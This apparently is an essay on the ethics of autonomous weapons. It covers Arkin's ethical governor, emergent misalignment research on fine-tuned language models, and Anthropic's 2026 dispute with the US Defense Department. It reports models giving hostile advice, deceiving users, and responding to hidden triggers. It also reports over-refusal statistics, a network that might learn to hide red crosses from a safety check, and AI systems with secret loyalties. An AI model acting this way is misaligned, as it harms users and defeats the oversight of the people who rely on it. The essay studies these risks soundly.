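The governor works from two lists. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are orders about when forces on a particular mission may shoot. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, and name the targets that the mission requires the robot to attack. Each entry has an explanation in plain English and a logical formula that the software can test. The robot fires only if all these conditions hold:

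1. Someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, it can manoeuvre for a better look.
3. The attack breaks no prohibition.
4. At least one obligation requires the attack.
5. Some combination of weapon and firing position keeps the expected harm to civilians and their property acceptably low.

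The fourth condition is stricter than the law. An enemy cook asleep in his tent is usually a lawful target, but the robot holds fire unless an order requires it to attack him. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that this requirement also makes it easier to say who is responsible, because somebody wrote the order. Before the mission, the operator has to read and accept each obligation individually and type his name.

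For the fifth condition, the prototype starts with the most effective weapon and tries every firing position that would destroy the target. It rejects positions that would break a prohibition and, from the rest, picks the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is too much, it tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon will do, it doesn't fire. How much harm is too much depends on the target's importance, which people rate from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no harm to civilians, while a target rated 5 can justify a lot.

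In one simulation, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a bomb would damage neither building. It allowed the attack, although its data included the taxi and the bomb might kill the people inside.

### Fighters at a cemetery

Another of Arkin's scenarios copies a real event from 2006, when American forces in Afghanistan found a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and decided not to bomb them. In the simulation, a drone flies a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked kill zones. It finds the fighters at a cemetery in one of these zones. Its control software orders a strike, as it does for any enemy it has identified.

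The governor first turns the drone's information into simple statements: the target is in a kill zone, it is a group of soldiers, the drone has identified it, and it is close to a cultural landmark. The governor then tests the prohibitions, one of which forbids attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark. The cemetery counts as a landmark, so the governor blocks the strike without checking for an obligation and gives the commander the reason. If the fighters had gathered on open ground elsewhere in the zone, this prohibition wouldn't have applied, and the governor would have gone on to the obligations and the expected harm.

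The rule protects the landmark regardless of what people are doing there. It would protect a mortar crew firing from among the gravestones, even though the law would generally let soldiers shoot back. It would not protect fighters burying a friend in an unmarked field. People made the right decision in 2006, so the scenario shows only that software can reproduce that decision.

The philosopher Don Howard gives a more favourable example in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard says Arkin's robot would not have fired on its own, because its prohibitions would have included the hospital's coordinates. But the American military's investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites. A governor with an empty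 list would have prevented the attack only if its designers had made it refuse to fire without an up-to-date one.

### A number called guilt

A second component, the ethical adaptor, deals with attacks that go wrong. After each attack, the robot compares the actual harm with the harm it predicted. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the software increases a number called guilt. Criticism from operators can also increase it. Arkin and colleagues say the robot doesn't feel guilty and that the number only changes its behaviour.

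The basic formula for the amount to add is *a* × (*β* − *θ*). Here *β* is a weighted total of the harm, *θ* is a threshold set for each robot, and *a* is a scaling factor that gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. In their worked example, which leaves out the threshold, a robot helicopter drops a guided bomb and expects no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two and badly damages a building. Each death counts 1, underestimating the deaths by one level counts 50, and underestimating the damage to buildings by one level counts 25. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75:

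0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This is enough for the software to switch off the guided bombs, the most destructive weapons. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again kills more civilians than predicted. Its guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the software switches off all its weapons until people have reviewed the mission or an operator intervenes. It can still fly reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

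Arkin and colleagues stress that these weights are arbitrary, but some problems would remain with better ones. The robot's self-assessment measures misjudgement more than harm, because it adds guilt only when harm exceeds the prediction. A robot that expects to kill ten civilians and does so adds none. The mission's importance also counts twice, since it raises the harm the robot may cause and then lowers the penalty for exceeding it. With *a* at 0.5, the value for important missions, the same error adds 38.5, so it would take three such errors instead of two to disarm the helicopter completely.

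Even so, it is better for a weapon to lose the use of its bombs after a bad mistake than to keep it. Zac Cogley's machine guilt was meant to go further and change how a robot judges similar cases later. Arkin's team planned something similar, a review after the mission that could add new prohibitions, but hadn't built it.

### Overruling the machine

An operator can stop the robot from firing with a single command. To make it fire after the governor has blocked it, two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must each send a coded authorisation. The system shows the operator every prohibition he is about to break, with the reasons, and he must tick off each one separately. It then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

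Arkin and colleagues say that after an override the robot is no longer autonomous but an extension of the people who gave the order, who accept full responsibility. This is part of their answer to Sparrow's argument about the responsibility gap, and it works well for overrides, because two named people have read the objections and chosen the attack anyway. It is less convincing when the governor wrongly approves an attack. If an operator agreed to attacks on convoys and the robot attacks a line of school buses, his signature doesn't make him responsible for a mistake he had no reason to expect.

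The team suggests it may be wise not to let anyone overrule the system when it refuses to fire, so that it can make mistakes only by holding fire. But its mistakes would be limited in this way only if its information were always right. A robot that mistakes the buses for army lorries can break the law without anyone overruling it.

### What American soldiers said in Iraq

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. He makes the usual points that a robot has no anger or fear and needn't protect itself, and adds that it may have better sensors, can combine information faster than a person, and could report crimes by the soldiers around it.

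Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), which surveyed soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. The table gives some of the results he quotes.

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
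| Agreed that they would report a comrade for unnecessarily damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or get important information, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

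The survey is good evidence that many soldiers fall short and that anger makes it worse, but much weaker evidence that robots would do better. It mostly asked about attitudes, beatings and damage to property, while the governor checks decisions to fire. Arkin quotes no figure from it for unlawful shootings, which we would need to compare soldiers with robots. A robot that never beat anyone could easily be worse than the soldiers in the survey if it sometimes bombed the wrong house.

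The results could also be a reason to train soldiers better. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the army added more battlefield ethics to its training after the survey. A 2011 study in *The Lancet* by Christopher Warner and colleagues found that soldiers in one brigade in Iraq reported less misconduct in their units after such training, although other things may have changed in the meantime.

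Arkin also cites Marshall's unreliable figure for how few infantrymen fired their weapons. Even if the figure were true, reluctance to shoot would hardly show that soldiers are dangerous to civilians.

Arkin also cites the case of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. He thinks it happened partly because people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, which robots needn't do. William Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, uses the same case against him in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, where he also blames a software fault. The ships' combat system had given the airliner a tracking label that had recently belonged to a fighter coming in to land. The airliner was climbing, but the system seemed to show an attacker descending. The crew's failure to question the computer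 supports Arkin's argument, but replacing the crew with another computer wouldn't have corrected the label.

Arkin and colleagues say that the governor can also warn an operator who is controlling the weapon himself, which is a simpler use of it. Suppose soldiers wrongly approve 4 in every 100 unlawful attacks, and so does the governor. If their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both to approve an attack would let through only 16 in every 10,000 unlawful ones. It would also block more lawful attacks, and the operator would need a working radio link. But if the aim is to protect civilians, a robot has to do better than a soldier with a governor, and the survey doesn't compare the two.

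### Whether the rules of war fit into code

Fleischman thinks the governor is impossible. He relies on a paper by Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, which follows the logician A. N. Prior in arguing that a formal system could capture all moral reasoning only if it had a complete description of every relevant rule and fact. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think a program might still handle part of ethics in a specific context. Fleischman replies that combat changes too quickly to count as a specific context. He concludes that computer scientists should condemn the project.

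The problem is serious for both distinction and proportionality. Arkin's code represents the identification of a target as a single true-or-false statement, but to establish that it is true, the robot has to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or a wounded man from one lying in ambush. Arkin's team assumes that this will become possible but admits that it is beyond the state of the art in most situations. For proportionality, the code needs a number for the target's importance, but a vital bridge may become worthless within hours if the enemy crosses it.

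Fleischman's argument is too broad, however, because it also applies to soldiers, who don't have a complete description of the battlefield either. The governor doesn't have to answer every moral question, since it can hold fire in uncertain cases. Its designers should worry about cases where it wrongly permits fire with high confidence, either because its sensor data is wrong or because nobody thought of the prohibition it needed.

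Another reply is to use the machines only where simple rules are enough. Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who argues that robots don't need to be sophisticated moral thinkers if a conscientious officer sends them only where they can recognise conditions that make an attack permissible. In the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, Arkin says it won't be possible to give robots human moral reasoning any time soon, and he too recommends narrow uses, at least for now.

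This is the best reply to Fleischman. A gun that shoots down missiles over a closed stretch of sea needs few rules, but someone still has to notice when the situation is no longer simple, such as when an airliner with a failed engine turns into the closed area. If the weapon works well at sea, an officer will also be tempted to use it to defend a city, where the same rules are much less adequate.

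Arandjelović thinks Burri concedes too much. He argues that people can't turn morality into rules because they judge inconsistently and disagree with one another, so critics of the robots demand more of machines than of humans. He is right that both should meet the same standard. But morality can be hard to turn into rules even where people agree. Everyone may agree that a soldier should spare a man who is surrendering, and still be unable to list all the ways a man might show that he is.

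### A moral machine that should not exist

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens has a different objection to giving machines an ethical theory. In "A Challenge for Machine Ethics" (2009), he argues that building a Kantian machine would violate Kant's ethics. For Kant, a moral agent is rational and free, and nobody may treat such a being merely as a means. But designers would make the machine to serve their own purposes and wouldn't leave it free to reject the rules they gave it. A machine that accepted Kant's ethics would have to conclude that its makers were wrong to build it. In "Out of Character" (2012), Tonkens argues that virtue ethics also forbids creating virtuous machines.

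The argument seems strongest for machines built to fight. A virtuous person might bring up a child to be brave and just, but not in order to own the child and send it to war. If the machine has moral status, the argument is close to Zárdai's complaint about beings made only for fighting.

Tonkens's objection doesn't apply to Arkin's governor, which is a set of tests attached to a weapon. Like a barrier at a level crossing, it isn't a moral agent that its engineers could enslave. The objection is more of a problem for Howard, who wants to add a learning system that develops moral habits, much as children do. If the system really became virtuous, Howard would have to explain why sending it to war is permissible. He could avoid the objection by saying that the system only behaves like a virtuous soldier, but then he couldn't also claim that it acts for the right reasons.

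### Whether a weapon should refuse its commanders

Arkin and colleagues say that a robot has a right, and even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, as human soldiers do. But the governor mostly checks orders against the laws of war and the rules for the mission. If a president lost an election and sent robots to seize the parliament, his officers could mark the building as a kill zone and call the guards enemy fighters. The governor would then check for nearby hospitals and landmarks, but not whether the president was still in office.

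A 2025 proposal would cover this case. In "Law-Following AI", Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. The agents would be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". They think earlier writers relied too much on translating laws into code, since today's language models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. If they are right, their proposal answers part of Fleischman's objection, though a model that can read the law may misjudge whether a man is surrendering.

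Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why this matters for coups in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025). Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse to make the attempt fail. In April 1961, for example, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent. President de Gaulle broadcast an appeal against them, which many conscripts heard on transistor radios. The conscripts refused to follow the rebel officers, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines that obey any order can do the jobs of soldiers and officials, a plotter no longer needs those people to cooperate.

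The military case for obedience is also strong. A platoon crossing a street under a robot's cover may die if the robot refuses to fire. An enemy who learns that the robot won't fire near cemeteries can put his guns beside one. Soldiers refuse individually, for their own reasons, but a thousand robots with the same software might all refuse at once because of the same mistake. American policy therefore requires tests to show that autonomous weapons will work as expected in realistic conditions.

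Refusal can also help a coup. When rebel troops marched on Berlin in March 1920, most of the German army's leaders wouldn't fight them, and the elected government had to flee. A general strike and uncooperative civil servants then defeated the rebels. A robot's designers might exploit this. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties, and a weapon that refuses its lawful commander might be obeying its manufacturer.

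None of this justifies making robots obey every order. A commander can plan around a robot's refusals if he knows beforehand what they will be, and they could be more predictable than a soldier's. A robot that refuses an order should hold fire and report it. It shouldn't arrest or attack the person who gave the order, because that would be much worse than doing nothing if the robot has misunderstood the situation. It should always obey an order to stop.

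Arkin's two-person override is a poor safeguard against a coup, since the operator and his superior may both be plotters. It would be safer to allow no override for attacks on the country's own parliament or citizens, or to give one of the keys to someone outside the army, such as a judge. Even then, the robots couldn't replace every human check. If a leader got the law changed first to make such orders legal, law-following robots would carry them out, while some soldiers would still refuse.

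### Rules for machines that learn

Arkin kept the kind of machine learning that neural networks use out of the governor and the adaptor. Their constraints can change only between missions and in a form people can read. A trained network could still control other parts of the weapon, for example by flying the drone and proposing attacks, while the governor's fixed rules decided whether it could fire.

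This arrangement has two weak points. First, the rules depend on the drone's information about the world, which today would come largely from learned image recognition. If the network classifies an ambulance as a troop carrier with high confidence, the governor will apply the rule about troop carriers. Second, if designers train the network by rewarding successful strikes while the governor is running, the network may learn, without anyone intending it, to approach buildings from angles where a red cross is out of the camera's view. Separate sensors for the governor would help, as would tests with targets that the network has never seen.

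Howard would go further and let the system learn part of its ethics. Arkin objects that nobody can reliably predict what a neural network will do or get it to justify its choices. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that the reasons they give are often made up afterwards. That is true, but an army gets to know its soldiers over months, and one soldier's bad judgement isn't copied to a thousand others at once, as a network's flaws could be.

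A designer who only partly trusted a trained model could let it block attacks but never authorise one that the rules forbid. The model could then stop an attack on a man who was surrendering in an unusual way. The robot would be less useful, because it would sometimes hold fire for no good reason.

Law-following AI depends much more on training than Arkin's design does. A language model learns to refuse unlawful orders, and there may be no separate list of rules to inspect. In Arkin's design, changing the rules that come from the laws of war takes special permission from two people, and an inspector could see that a prohibition was missing. If someone retrained the language model to ignore the same prohibition, an inspector might find out only by giving it an unlawful order and seeing whether it obeyed.

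## Language models fine-tuned to do harm, and what else they learn

A designer who fine-tunes a language model to attack tanks on command presumably wants to add that disposition without changing the others. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this sometimes works and sometimes fails badly, and that the designer may not notice the failure.

### Six thousand pieces of faulty code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asked for help with code and the reply was code with a security flaw and no warning about it. GPT-4o then wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new tasks, as the researchers expected.

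The researchers didn't expect the fine-tuned model to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. When a user complained of boredom, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. When a user was fed up with a husband, it suggested having him killed. The researchers sampled many answers to eight such questions and had GPT-4o score each one for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones that its makers didn't intend, 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

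The 20 per cent figure is probably too high as a general estimate, because the team picked the eight questions for the interesting behaviour they produced. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. That is still a lot for a model that nobody had trained to be hostile. Recommending a murder is also different from committing one, and Betley and colleagues admit that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

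The team trained other models for comparison. One learned from secure code written for the same requests and did not become misaligned, so practice at programming wasn't the cause. Another learned to comply with harmful requests, but it didn't show the same broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests. This is mildly good news for armies, which want a model that will help with dangerous work when told to but won't do harm unprompted.

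In the last comparison, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the users now asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class about security. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intention a reply suggests as well as its content. Writing flawed code for a teacher who wants an example is helpful, even though slipping the same flaw into a stranger's program would be sabotage.

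### Why the harm spreads

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning on sabotage strengthens the nasty ones. The main evidence is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to Betley and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model, which they call a "toxic persona", that grew stronger with training on insecure code and then became active on unrelated questions too.

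Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think talk of an evil persona explains little. They studied 12 combinations of models and harmful training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the training examples by comparing the activity each produced inside the model. After fine-tuning, the closest questions drew the most malicious answers, with an average correlation between distance and malice of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. They averaged answers over batches of up to 20 questions, so a forecast for any single question would probably be less reliable.

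Rewriting the training data in a different format, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. No single internal warning sign worked for every model, and this result matters more to a designer. When Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

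The number of bad examples doesn't predict very well how misaligned a model becomes. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5 per cent of the bad data led to misalignment rates of up to 60 per cent, while another selection of the same size led to only 20 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reasons to be more sceptical of the whole effect. A handful of good examples seemed to realign the misaligned models almost at once, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push models repeatedly into and out of misalignment. They conclude that the effect is brittle, and that some of it may come from quirks of the data and the tests.

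### What a stated purpose can hide

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) re-examined the models trained on insecure code that had been requested for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers put the same questions inside a note like those in the training data, which said that the user was preparing a class and that the request was for legitimate purposes only, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. In one, the model was asked for its views on men and women and replied that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with rates of 0.3 to 0.4 per cent.

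So the stated purpose removed GPT-4.1's misalignment in ordinary conversation, but some still appeared when prompts used the wording of that purpose. The same team found a larger effect of this kind after training on insecure code mixed with harmless conversation. In those tests, an instruction to write the answer inside a piece of Python code triggered the misalignment.

| What GPT-4.1 trained on | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, questions that resemble the training |
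|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversation | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

OpenAI's researchers found that insecure code had to make up at least 75 per cent of the training examples to cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later found some misalignment at 5 per cent when they gave the model the right cue.

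Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers start every bad training example with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or explains it, then leave the instruction out after training. It cut misalignment from about 20 per cent to 3 per cent in one small OpenAI model, according to Schreiber and Goldstein, and Anthropic has reported that it helps in training its own models. But the behaviour can return under instructions that look harmless. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When the researchers later told the models never to adopt unexpected characters, some of the models gave their name as Hitler.

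A person reading the instructions would have trouble telling which ones will trigger harmful behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers produce activity inside the model similar to the activity the training instruction produced, and that this similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than the similarity of the texts does.

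### Which models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, which anyone can download, only two showed it in both training runs. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and thirteen sets of training data, also found wide differences between models, but no clear link with size. The increase in deception was especially consistent. Models with similar overall scores could behave very differently, so a designer who looked only at the overall score might miss a large increase in lying.

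Better initial training doesn't seem to be enough to protect a model from harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on four models initially trained on different text, including one trained on extra material about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

Stopping the fine-tuning early is more promising. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early could have preserved at least 90 per cent of the skill without significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted that this would work, because the skill and the misalignment were too closely linked in the model they examined. Whether early stopping works may depend on the model and on the prompts used to test it. One of the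 models that Schreiber and Goldstein stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version when given prompts designed to provoke misalignment.

Li and colleagues found the effect in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, so it is not confined to old models. But most of the evidence comes from open models and from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and it is uncertain how far it applies to the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

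### Models tuned for soldiers

No known study has trained a model to make lethal decisions and then tested how it behaved in other situations, though armies and their contractors may have done such work in secret. The closest published measurements come from EdgeRunner AI, which makes and sells language models for military use and so has an interest in the results.

In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The fine-tuned model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of their own tests of subjects such as infantry work and battlefield medicine. Its scores barely fell on general tests, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. They didn't report whether the model had become more hostile or deceptive.

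A second vendor paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), directly examines one disposition, refusal. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model would probably treat as unsafe. The company put them to 31 public models and three of its own. The table gives some of the results. The remaining replies were mostly vague or blank.

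| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (gpt-oss-20b with military training) | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B after the company reduced its refusals | 69.5% | 29.0% |

Training on military material left the refusal rate almost unchanged. A model can evidently learn a great deal about war without becoming more likely to discuss it, so military subject matter doesn't by itself change every disposition.

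Reducing the refusals lowered the model's average score on military tasks by 2 per cent and its TruthfulQA score by 13 per cent. Models trained on insecure code also do worse on TruthfulQA, so the larger drop could be a sign of emergent misalignment. It could also reflect a general decline in reasoning, since the company found that its most heavily altered models reasoned wrongly more often. The company ran no test for emergent misalignment that could distinguish the two explanations.

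The company says that military models should lose only the safety behaviours that get in the way of a mission. That assumes a designer can remove those behaviours and keep the others. The model that Betley's team trained to comply with harmful requests gives this assumption some support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports less encouraging results from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before any harmful fine-tuning, it scored 7 per cent for misalignment because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. When the researchers fine-tuned both versions on incorrect answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

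We can only infer what training a model for lethal decisions would do. A model that learned to propose lawful strikes to officers who had asked for them would be more like the one that wrote flawed code for teachers than the one that sabotaged its users. Mistakes in the data may be the bigger danger. Suppose an army trains a model on 10,000 past strikes, and 500 of them hit ambulances or weddings but were recorded as successes. That is 5 per cent, and Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment at that proportion with code. The same might not be true of strikes, but an army would be unwise to assume so.

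All this concerns models that produce language. An image classifier that can only label objects as tanks or lorries can't recommend murder, though it can learn the wrong labels.

### Reasons for soldiers and reasons for models

Kilner thinks that soldiers who learn to kill by reflex need a justification for it, or what they did may damage them later. In the experiment with the legitimate purpose, the model produced the same harmful code, but the training did much less damage to its other behaviour when the request came with an acceptable reason. This resembles Kilner's view of soldiers and might lead someone to test his lessons on real ones, but it isn't evidence that the lessons work.

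The reason given in the prompt didn't have to be true. The users were invented and there was no class to teach, whereas Kilner wants soldiers to have a justification that will hold up when they think about it years later. The reason didn't have to be good, either. Dubiński and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a model on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and this also reduced misalignment once they removed the instruction. Nobody would expect calling recruits murderers before every drill to make them gentler when they came home. Anything in the prompt that accounts for the bad reply seems to help the model, apparently because training then doesn't have to change how it replies in general as much.

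A soldier's conscience also involves more than what he says. He remembers the man he shot, judges what he did, and may refuse to do it again even if refusing harms him. The researchers measured how often a model produced certain kinds of text. Fine-tuning had adjusted the numbers that determine which words come next. A model can produce an ugly sentence about women without having any opinion of them, and it can stop producing such sentences without understanding why they were wrong. GPT-4.1 behaved well until a prompt mentioned legitimate purposes. If a soldier behaved decently except when somebody used that phrase, we would conclude that he had learned when to apply the justification without ever understanding it.

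### What designers can now foresee

Sparrow excuses careful designers partly because nobody can fully predict what a machine that learns will do. In 2024 that excuse would have been fair for someone whose model began recommending murder after being fine-tuned on faulty code, since the effect surprised even the researchers who discovered it. The excuse is much weaker now that the effect is known. Schreiber and Goldstein even give the example of a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less often and accidentally gets one that deceives its users.

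Designers still can't predict exactly which model will go wrong, or on which question, but they now know what kind of harm to expect, so they have a duty to check for it.

Besides questioning the finished model, the designer should train a second model on a harmless version of the same data, as Betley's team did, to see which changes come from the harmful content. He should repeat the training several times, because results vary from run to run, and score lying, hostility and disobedience separately. The tests should also use the formats in which the model will work, such as fire orders, map references and messages saying that someone has authorised an attack. Almost every message to a military model is likely to contain a cue from its training data, whereas such cues may be rare in messages to a chatbot.

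Rare faults take many tests to find. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the right cue. At that rate, a tester who sampled 100 answers would have about a two in three chance of seeing no misaligned ones. The tester would need about 730 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

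Inspecting training data is useful but not enough. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, then deleted any sequences containing numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. So a designer who uses one model to generate training data for another has to test the first model as well, even if the data looks harmless.

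Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning GPT-4o with much smaller adjustments at each step removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98 per cent of its performance on the task. Because this precaution sacrifices so little performance, a designer who doesn't try it has no good excuse if the model later deceives the officers who rely on it. An army that fine-tunes the model again after buying it becomes responsible for testing it, provided the supplier has told the army that the earlier test results no longer apply.

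A designer who has done all this may still miss a trigger that nobody could reasonably have guessed, and then his ignorance excuses him, at least for the first failure. A designer who tested the model only in ordinary conversation has no such excuse, because there is now public evidence that such tests can miss the problem. If a model keeps failing and its designer can't find out why, he should leave it out of the weapon, however good it is at picking targets.

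## Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude, its family of general-purpose language models, in autonomous weapons, partly because it didn't think Claude was reliable enough. It lost its military contracts as a result. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

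### From a memo to a blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute, and the two sides mostly agreed on the facts it sets out. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while they were discussing putting Claude on a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

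On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, issued a memo on AI strategy that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Meanwhile Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said that if the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

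Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach an agreement, and the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

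### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in two different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to the product | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
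| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't meet the first definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. In a memo, the department had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But the government didn't answer Anthropic's evidence that it can't access a model after delivering it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

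Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas held that a company manipulates a model, in the sense of the second law, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but thought a supplier's motives made no difference under the law. He also rejected the free-speech claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's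 Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

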